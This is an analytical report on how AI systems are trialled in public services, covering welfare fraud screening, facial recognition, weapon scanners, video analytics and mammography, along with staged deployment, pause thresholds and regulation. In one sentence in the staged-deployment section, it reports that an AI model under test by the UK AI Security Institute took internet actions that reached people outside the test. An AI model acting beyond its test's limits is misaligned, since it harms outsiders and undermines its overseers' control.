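The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources differ little on bias, since a gap of this size in a sample of this size is inconclusive. Their disagreement about performance is harder to resolve because they also disagree about whether there was a comparison. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with, while the Pulitzer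 Center article says a human reviewed the same applications.

The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, may explain this. It describes an employee checking whether each flagged application deserved investigation. The employee knew the model's decision, so the check was not independent. Staff could still refer applications the model had passed, but they did not check all of them as they did the flagged ones.

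The project manager wanted to test for about 12 more months, which at the same pace would have brought in roughly the number of applications needed. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

An advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed the project since March 2022. It argued that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A data scientist who had worked on the model pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers, who have biases of their own. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither depends much on the pilot's results. But the results changed what the city did, so the trial was informative even though it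 was too small to settle the question of bias.

### New Zealand: fewer incidents in 25 supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, tested live facial recognition in 25 stores for six months from February 2024. The watchlists covered people who had previously behaved in seriously harmful ways in the stores. Unlike most of the police trials, this trial tested operational effectiveness, meaning whether the system reduced such behaviour.

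Scarlatti, an analytics firm, estimated the effect by comparing how harmful behaviour changed during the trial in stores with and without the system. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* reports the main result in its title. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the system prevented about 100 serious incidents, including assaults, abuse and disorderly conduct. Together, these figures imply that the 25 stores had about 525 incidents with the system instead of about 625 without it, or an average of 21 per store over six months instead of 25.

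The trial needed comparison stores because crime was changing across the company anyway. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island announced that retail crime had fallen by 8% in a quarter across all its stores, and estimated that the system had avoided 130 incidents, more than the final figure. By the final report, the company reported that retail crime in July to September was 41% higher than a year earlier. Neither company-wide figure measures the cameras' effect. The comparison still depends on how similar the two groups of stores were. If the company had put cameras in the stores that had just had their worst months, some of the improvement would have been regression to the mean.

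Staff could record an assault whether or not the software had recognised the attacker. This was an important strength of the outcome measure, because it would still count assaults by people the software missed. However, staff knew whether their store had the system. The trial would have understated the system's benefit if having it made staff report incidents more diligently, and overstated the benefit if it made them less diligent.

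The software raised 1,742 alerts, and staff approached the person in about half of them. Scarlatti attributed about half of the reduction to these approaches, or roughly one incident prevented per 17 approaches. The rest came from deterrence, according to iStart's *Fighting violence with facial recognition*. This split is probably less reliable than the total, because nobody knows what a person would have done if staff had left them alone.

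Staff approached the wrong person nine times, about 1% of all approaches, and asked two of those people to leave. *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, an article by the consumer group Consumer NZ, objects that the company collected no data on the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. Nine cases would have been too few to measure bias, but the data could have given an early sign of it.

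Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports 225.9 million face scans. That is about 50,000 per store per day, far more than a typical supermarket has customers, so the system must have counted many people repeatedly. Dividing errors by this total would make any error rate look tiny.

Michael Webster, the Privacy Commissioner, ran his own inquiry during the trial and published his findings in June 2025. He found that the trial's model complied with the Privacy Act and that the system had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violent incidents (Office of the Privacy Commissioner). He also required improvements before wider use and raised concerns about the effects on Māori and Pacific people. Having an outside regulator examine the trial as it happened was a valuable check because Scarlatti, which evaluated the trial, had also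 designed it.

According to B2B News (2025), the inquiry also set out to judge whether facial recognition worked better than less intrusive alternatives. That would have required a third group of stores that spent the same money on an alternative, such as security guards. The company had already decided, at least temporarily, to keep the system running in all 25 stores while it waited for Scarlatti's final report.

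### New York: 2,749 scans and four sentences

In March 2024, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced that the police would test how well weapon scanners worked in the subway. Fortune (2024) reported that critics had accused the scanners' maker, Evolv, of doctoring earlier test results, so an independent test would have been especially useful.

The police used the scanners at 20 stations over 30 days that summer. Adams called the programme "very impressive" in late August, according to ArcaMax. But the police released no figures until October, a few hours after City & State's *The NYPD piloted weapon scanners in subways two months ago* (2024) reported that they were withholding the results.

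The police's four-sentence statement reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives and 12 knives, and did not mention finding any guns. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the statement omitted how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many passengers refused. The police also did not disclose whether the knives were illegal to carry, or whether the false positives were for suspected knives or guns.

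| What the figures give | Result |
|---|---|
| False alarms per scan | 4.3% |
| Share of alarms that found a knife, if all 12 came from alarms | 12 of 130, or 9% |
| Average scans per station | 137 |
| False alarms expected among 20,000 passengers at the same rate | About 860 |

The police could have run the scanners for another month without learning how well they detect guns because, as with the railway pilot in London, finding nothing does not show whether the scanners missed anything. They could have tested this in a day by having officers walk through the scanners with disabled guns. If the scanners had detected the gun on all of 60 such passes, the miss rate would probably be below about 5%.

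amNewYork reported that the Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". The pilot did not measure how well the scanners detected weapons, so that judgment goes too far on detection. But the false alarm rate alone raises serious doubts about scanning every passenger at a busy station. Supporters could argue that visible scanners discourage people from bringing weapons at all. To test that, the police would have needed to compare weapons or violence at these stations with similar stations that had ordinary bag searches, but they published no such comparison. Shortly before releasing the results, the police said they were still evaluating the pilot and had no contract with Evolv.

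### France: correct alerts that were no use

When the French parliament authorised an experiment with software that analyses live video, it required an evaluation in the same law. From April 2024, the Paris police, the transport operators SNCF and RATP, and the city of Cannes used the software at concerts, sports events and the Olympics. They used it to look for eight kinds of event, such as someone entering a forbidden area, a dangerously dense crowd or an abandoned bag. The law prohibited facial recognition.

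A committee with an independent chairman examined the results. Its members included parliamentarians, data protection and technology specialists, and representatives of the organisations using the software. They watched the software being used in control rooms, questioned operators and heard from civil liberties groups. But they adopted their protocol only on 25 July 2024, three months after the first live use and the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. By then the government had chosen the suppliers. Almost all the evidence concerns one company, Wintics, because only Cannes used a competitor.

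*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025) distinguishes between technical and operational false positives. If the software reports a person on the railway tracks and nobody is there, the false positive is technical. It is operational if the person is a maintenance worker who is supposed to be there, because the detection is correct but the alert wastes the operator's time. RATP, which runs much of the Paris metro, counted both types during the Olympics.

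| Event | Alerts | Technically correct | Operationally useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |
| Dense crowd | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |

The last column shows that only 14 of 2,085 alerts were useful. An evaluator who considered this would be much less sure about buying the software for two of the three tasks than one who looked only at the third column. SNCF, the national rail company, had a similar experience with abandoned objects. Of its 270 alerts during the Olympics, 168 were technical mistakes and 81 were for things like cleaning equipment, which left 21 worth checking.

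The software did worse at other tasks. It mistook car headlights and illuminated signs for fires. The police dropped fall detection before using it live because the software confused people who had fallen over with any object of a similar size. At the Cannes film festival, the competing product raised 37,194 alarms, and none of those that operators dealt with needed an officer on the ground. It did better at later events, after staff had chosen lower cameras and had more time to adjust the settings. This suggests that the first results partly reflected a rushed installation.

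The committee could say little about events the software missed. It repeatedly asked the operators to check samples of video, and would have liked them to leave bags or stage intrusions as tests, but few did any checking. An exception at the Olympic rowing site shows how easy a check could be. The software had detected two police patrols in a forbidden area, and when the committee asked, the police checked their records and confirmed that no other patrol had been there that day.

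Some operators had also set the alert thresholds so high that there was little to evaluate. RATP received no alerts for sudden crowd movements during the Olympics, which might mean that the crowds were calm or that the software would have missed a dangerous surge.

The Games were a poor place to measure the software's usefulness because so many police, soldiers and volunteers were on site that somebody would probably have noticed an incident without it. SNCF recorded three interventions resulting from its alerts during the Olympics, and the Paris police recorded one in the whole experiment. The committee judged the operational value "limited but real", partly because operators could direct their attention to possible risks even when no intervention followed.

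The report left the choice to politicians, who later decided to extend the trial. In February 2025, a report by the Senate, the upper house, found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and identified several arguments for continuing. A bill for the 2030 Winter Games then proposed two more years. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) sought to delete the article containing this extension but failed, and the Senate adopted the bill's final text in February 2026.

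Extending an inconclusive trial can be sensible, particularly when the first one was rushed, but the reason given in a later amendment at the Assemblée nationale is harder to justify. The amendment would continue the experiment until the end of 2030 because its operational usefulness "has been demonstrated", although the committee had found much less than that. A longer experiment will also produce little new evidence about misses unless the operators now stage the tests the committee asked for.

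### Sweden: waiting to see who was missed

The Swedish trial tested whether software could help radiologists read breast scans without missing more cancers. In standard practice, two radiologists read each scan. Under the new method, software called Transpara sorted the scans to be read by either one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to one method or the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

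Nobody takes biopsies from women whose scans look normal, which could have left the trial with verification bias. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by counting interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. For example, a woman might find a lump herself and go to her doctor. Her diagnosis does not depend on the software having flagged her, so it provides the ground truth that most street trials lack.

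HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That is about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. The share of cancers detected at screening follows from a simple formula:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. These percentages imply that the radiologists found about 338 of 420 cancers with the software and 262 of 355 without it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The higher detection rate with the software therefore did not come from more false alarms among healthy women.

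The result is good but easy to overstate. Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing and would have appeared later, and a few might never have caused harm. Chance may also have given one group somewhat more cancers than the other. Two years of follow-up can't separate these explanations or show whether fewer women will die.

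The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant either. The counts are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. But this was a non-inferiority trial, a one-sided version of an equivalence test, designed to rule out the new method being worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it did so. A hospital short of radiologists would benefit from a method that misses no more cancers and takes less of their time.

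The trial was on a public register. Gommers and colleagues list its funders as the Swedish Cancer Society, a group of regional cancer centres and the Swedish government; the software company is not among them. They concluded that health services may consider using the method in practice. Their results are for version 1.7.0 of Transpara, not later versions.

### What medicine has that street trials lack

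| Trial | Comparison | What could reveal a miss | Who evaluated it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Caseworkers' earlier results; sources disagree about the pilot itself | Staff referring an application the model had passed | The city, then journalists | The city stopped |
| New Zealand | Stores without the system | Incidents in the store, with or without an alert | Scarlatti, which designed the trial, and a regulator | The company continued |
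| New York | None published | Nothing published | The police | No contract when the results appeared |
| France | None | Occasional checks by operators | A committee created by law | Parliament backed an extension |
| Sweden | Women randomly assigned to either method | Up to two years of follow-up | Medical researchers | A recommendation to consider routine use |

The Swedish researchers used an outcome that almost everyone accepts. A laboratory can usually establish whether a woman has cancer, though doctors may disagree about which cancers need treatment. Amsterdam's model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted its staff had applied subjectively. In France, each operator had to decide for itself what counted as an abandoned object. If two evaluators can look at the same event and disagree about whether the system was right, a larger trial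 won't help until they agree on a definition.

The Swedish trial could randomise individual women because reading one woman's scan does not affect the next woman. A supermarket camera affects everyone who walks in, so the company could only have randomised stores or days, as police did in the crime-prediction experiments.

Follow-up is the hardest feature of medical trials to copy on the street. Health records can link a later diagnosis to the original scan, but a person who carries a gun past a scanner and goes home leaves no record. The closest substitute is seeding, in which testers send known test cases past the scanner, using volunteers, bags or disabled weapons.

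Amsterdam's trial could have been much closer to the Swedish one, because a welfare office deals with people one at a time. The city could have randomly assigned each of the 1,600 applications to the model or a caseworker for screening. Investigators could then have examined the flagged applications without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. The city already investigates some people after it has started paying them, and an overpayment discovered a year later is the welfare equivalent of an interval cancer. Overpayments are a less reliable measure of what screening missed, however, because officials find them mainly where they choose to look.

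The city could have checked a random sample of the applications that passed to estimate how many serious errors screening had missed. Suppose 1,400 passed, and investigators checked 300 of them and found six with serious errors. The city could then have estimated that screening had missed about 28 such applications, with a plausible range of 13 to 60. This would have meant investigating 300 people whom nobody suspected, in a system where an investigation can mean a home visit. The city could have limited the checks to paperwork and promised that they would have no consequences, as it had done before the pilot.

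## When should a trial expand, pause or stop?

Amsterdam tested its welfare model on past applications, then on new ones, and stopped when the second test did not reassure the city about discrimination. Evaluators call this approach staged deployment. Organisers expand a system's use in steps and require evidence before each one, which limits how many people a bad system can affect before anybody notices.

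### Six stages

| Stage | Who is exposed | What it can show | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Only the people whose images or records the testers use | Error rates on known cases, and differences between groups or products | Both error rates within the protocol's limits, at the planned threshold and watchlist length |
| Consenting volunteers | Volunteers, and passers-by who share the street with them | Misses and false alerts with real cameras, light and crowds | A hit rate that would make the system worth having, at the kind of site where it will be used |
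| Live running with no action on alerts | Everyone who passes, though officers stop nobody | How many alerts a normal day brings, and whether equipment copes | Enough plausible alerts to be useful, and few false ones |
| Limited live use with action | Everyone who passes; staff may stop the people flagged | What staff do with an alert, and what goes wrong | Staff reject most bad alerts, and no serious incident remains unexplained |
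| Comparative trial across sites | People at many sites | Whether outcomes are better than they would have been anyway | The protocol's criterion for success |
| Routine use with monitoring | Everyone, with no end date | Rare errors, slow decline and long-term effects | Continued good results, or the system goes back down |

The protocol should set the figures the system must meet for each step before the stage begins, and someone who does not run the project should decide whether it has met them. Software that can do little harm, such as a program that sorts pothole reports, can skip some stages.

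The Metropolitan Police took the stages out of order. They began acting on alerts in real crowds in 2016, held their volunteer-only trial in April 2019, and announced routine use in January 2020 without having run a comparative trial.

Some systems are easy to run live without acting on their output. Kent Police ran crime-prediction software for 58 days without giving patrols its maps, and a welfare office could score applications without showing anyone the scores. This is awkward with facial recognition, because officers can hardly let a man wanted for rape walk past in order to collect data. A force could leave dangerous people off the watchlist during this phase and look for them in the usual ways. It would still be scanning everyone who passed, so it would need a legal basis even if officers stopped nobody.

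Organisers must also make sure that a test meant to have no consequences really has none. In July 2026, an AI model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took actions over the internet that reached people outside the test. A camera system is much simpler, but an alert that appears by mistake on a patrol officer's phone could still lead the officer to stop someone.

### What to borrow from drug testing

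Researchers usually test a new drug's safety on a small group (phase I), look for signs that it works and for the best dose (phase II), compare it with existing treatment in a large randomised trial (phase III), and watch for rare side effects once it is on sale (phase IV). In 2020 the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed equivalent phases for algorithms: accuracy on stored cases, comparison with human experts, trials of their effect in practice, and monitoring in routine use. He noted that nearly all published evaluations of medical and policing algorithms had stopped at the first phase, and very few had reached the third.

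The most useful thing to borrow from drug regulation is the burden of proof, which normally requires a company to show that its product works before selling it. Police forces can buy facial recognition before anyone has shown that it catches more people than the same officers would catch without it.

The comparison with drug trials is partly misleading because a drug's formula stays the same after the trial, while a supplier may update its AI software several times a year. The version that passed the trial may no longer exist when a city starts routine use.

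Harms to rights are also harder to detect than medical side effects. A patient with a rash can tell a doctor, who can report it. According to Statewatch, the Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition to police a protest in May 2026. Someone who stayed at home because of the cameras would not appear in any log of alerts, stops or complaints. None of the London, South Wales, Berlin or Nice trials set out to measure such harms. An empty incident log, even after a long trial, is therefore weak evidence that a system is harmless. Organisers also need a legal assessment before the trial and surveys of people who might stay away.

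Finally, an AI system's effects usually vary more from place to place than a drug's do. A camera van's results depend on the light, the crowd, the watchlist and how many officers are free to respond, so an arrest rate from central London is a poor guide to the rate in a market town. A comparative trial needs varied sites, and a new kind of site needs its own check even after the trial has succeeded.

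### How many false alerts should trigger a pause?

Before a trial produces any arrests or mistakes, organisers should decide when they would pause it. The College of Policing wants forces to report their false alert rate to the senior officer responsible. Its guidance on performance gives the limit for that rate as 1 in 1,000, but doesn't give a number of false alerts at which the officer should pause the system.

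At exactly 1 in 1,000, the first 10,000 faces would produce ten false alerts on average. An acceptable system will often produce more than ten by chance, so a force that paused at 11 would pause needlessly much of the time. If false alerts are independent, the chance of *k* or more is:

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ (e^(−10) × 10^*i* ÷ *i*!), summing over *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

The chance is 8.3% for 15 or more and 4.9% for 16 or more. A force that accepts a 5% risk of a needless pause should therefore pause at 16.

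By the same method, the force could conclude that the system was acceptable (a true rate below 1 in 1,000) only if it saw four or fewer false alerts. If it saw between five and 15, it should stay at the same stage and collect more data.

Checking repeatedly makes a needless pause more likely. If the force applies the limit of 16 to each new batch of 10,000 faces, a system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 39% chance of at least one needless pause in ten batches (1 − 0.951¹⁰). To keep the total risk to 5%, the force can allow a risk of only about 0.5% at each check, so it needs stronger evidence before it pauses. The table applies this stricter standard to the running total.

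| Faces scanned so far | False alerts expected at 1 in 1,000 | Pause at this total if checking only once | Pause at this total if checking ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 29 | 33 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 63 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 118 | 128 |

The disadvantage is that the force will take longer to catch a bad system. If the true rate is 2 in 1,000, the force would catch it within the first 10,000 faces 84% of the time with a limit of 16, but only 53% of the time with a limit of 20. By 20,000 faces, it would have caught it nearly 90% of the time using the running total. A force may lose a few days of deployments to a needless pause, whereas a missed fault can lead officers to stop innocent people, so a force could reasonably accept more than a 5% risk of pausing needlessly.

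Repeated checking is more dangerous when organisers are looking for a reason to expand. If a system's true false alert rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of ten batches will have four or fewer false alerts. A force that waited for such a batch and then announced success would be misleading itself, because chance alone could have produced the result.

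The College's limit is also too loose to reveal a fault in a good modern system. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that the Essex software produces one false alert per 57,000 faces. At that rate, 10,000 faces would produce two or more false alerts only about 1.4% of the time. Staff should therefore inspect the cameras and the watchlist photographs after two, long before the count reaches the 16 that would require a pause. Essex Police paused in 2025 after only three, though they also had a critical test report to consider.

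As in the seeded tests, one person can cause several false alerts, so the force should count the people wrongly flagged as well as the alerts. Some events, such as officers arresting the wrong person because of an alert, should pause a trial however rare they are.

Trials also need a rule for stopping when a system achieves nothing. Suppose a force decides that fewer than one correct alert per 20,000 faces would not justify the cost. If the true rate were one per 20,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of scanning 60,000 faces without a correct alert. The London railway pilot scanned roughly 28,000 faces per deployment, so it would have reached 60,000 during the third of its first 18 deployments. British Transport Police could then have paused the trial and sent volunteers past the cameras to find out whether the software was missing people.

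### Why changes send a system back

A trial's results apply to the version of the system that was tested. Computer Weekly reports that earlier versions of NEC's NeoFace software had an average false positive rate of one in 1,000 with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The laboratory's figure for the version it tested in 2022 scales to about one in 20,000 with a watchlist of 3,000 images. The newer version's false positive rate seems to have been about 20 times lower, although the tests may have differed in other ways. The old figures would have understated the new software's accuracy, and the next update could just as easily make something worse.

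Small changes to the threshold also matter. In the laboratory's test of the Essex software, lowering the threshold by 3.5 points roughly doubled the false alerts, and lowering it from 55 to 50 tripled them.

A sharper camera could recognise more people but raise the alert after they had turned the corner. The College of Policing warns that high-resolution video with several faces in each frame needs a lot of processing power. It asks forces to measure recognition time, the average delay between a person passing the camera and the alert.

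| Change | Stage to return to | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | Stored data | Run the old and new versions on the same video, then test with volunteers |
| New threshold | Stored data | Recalculate both error rates, for each group, from saved scores |
| New camera or camera position | Volunteers | A seeded test on site, including recognition time |
| New kind of place, such as Underground stations | Volunteers | A seeded test, then a short period of live running with no action |
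| New purpose, such as policing protests | Limited live use | A new legal assessment, with observers at the first deployments |

Going back a stage need not take long. If a force has kept its volunteers' video, with their permission, it can test a new threshold in an afternoon. Suppliers may object that constant retesting discourages improvements. The objection has some merit when an update fixes a security flaw, so the force can install such a fix immediately and test it afterwards. It can group ordinary updates and test them twice a year.

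The Home Office says that the algorithm in the vans it funds has already been independently tested. That testing is good evidence for the first stage, but it doesn't cover each force's cameras, photographs and streets. Essex Police says that its software supplier is working on further changes to its algorithm. Each changed version will need a new test before the force relies on it.

### What Article 60 requires

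In the EU, companies that test certain high-risk AI systems on the public must follow Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which covers areas such as policing and welfare. It has applied since 2 August 2026, because July's amendments left the Act's general starting date unchanged, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The main conditions are:

- The company must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale.
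- The authority must approve the plan and the test. If it does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat both as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- The test may last no longer than it needs to, and six months at most. The company can extend it by up to six months if it first tells the authority why.
- People with suitable qualifications, training and authority must oversee the test, both at the company and at the organisation using the system.
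- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The authority can inspect a test without warning. The company must report any serious incident. It must also reduce the risk immediately, or else suspend or end the test, and have a procedure for recalling the system quickly if the test ends this way.

The reversal rule works well for welfare, where an office can restore a payment it wrongly refused. Police cannot undo a street stop, so for live facial recognition the rule suits the stages before officers act on alerts much better than the stages after. The time limit protects people from a "trial" that never ends, but it could also prevent a good study. A full year is enough for the randomised design with 300 trial days described earlier, but not for the two years of follow-up in the Swedish screening trial.

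Outsiders may learn little from tests run under Article 60 of the EU AI Act. Companies must register tests for law enforcement, migration and border control in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Article 60 requires them to report the final outcome to the authority, but not to publish it. It also has stricter rules for starting a test than for what follows, since it does not require evidence of benefit before the company sells the system.

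### Britain's vans and its missing law

Article 60 does not bind British police, and Parliament has not passed a specific law on facial recognition. The government consulted on one from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). In January, while the consultation was open, the Home Office said it would pay for 40 more camera vans. Statewatch puts the new total at 50, enough for at least one per force in England and Wales. By mid-2026, at least four regional forces had used live facial recognition for the first time, all within about six months.

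The government did not think the police had to wait. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the minister wrote that a legal framework for using the technology already existed. Liberty urged the government to halt the expansion during the consultation. The Home Office expected any new law to take about two years to pass (Computer Weekly), so a halt until it passed would have lasted far longer than the consultation.

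The government published its response on 4 November 2026. It plans to require independent tests for bias and to allow facial recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present. The proposed watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, which would give outsiders a way to halt a system after its rollout. But the announcement does not include a requirement that a force show more arrests or less crime before expanding. It repeats the figure of a 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon, which was measured without a comparison area.

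The promised Police Reform Bill, which is meant to contain the new framework, had not reached Parliament by 17 November. In a statement that day, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner said that legislation was urgently needed and that practice differed between the forces he had recently observed. Forces are therefore receiving the vans before the legislation is in place and before anyone has published a comparative trial.

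### How fast to go

Supporters of a quick rollout argue that delay leaves offenders at large. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after facial recognition alerts in 2024–25, or about 80 a month. If a quarter of those people would otherwise have stayed free, a six-month delay would have left about 120 at large, some of them dangerous. Supporters can also point to the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where, according to the Home Office, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Critics may question the stops of the other 79, who were not arrested for a breach.

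Critics reply that early expansion is hard to undo. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation. Once a force has bought vans, trained staff and announced arrests, its leaders will find it hard to admit that the money was wasted. The uses of a technology also tend to grow. France created its national DNA database for a narrow group of very serious offences, and after successive extensions it held nearly three million profiles by 2018.

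Expansion can also leave evaluators with no comparison, because once vans regularly visit every town centre, there is nowhere left to measure what would have happened without them. This seems the strongest reason to leave some town centres out of an expansion, since evaluators may not get another chance to make that comparison.

The two sides are arguing partly about different stages. Tests on stored data and volunteers take weeks and delay few arrests, so there is little excuse for skipping them. A comparative trial takes longer, but it need not delay the rollout if the vans arrive gradually and a lottery decides the order. The case for waiting is stronger for permanent cameras than for a van on loan, because vans are easier to withdraw. Essex Police stopped using theirs for months.

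A government could also make funding for each van expire after 18 months unless the force published results that met its protocol. It would have to put that condition in writing before the first van arrives. An end date alone is not enough, since the French parliament extended its video experiment after an inconclusive evaluation.
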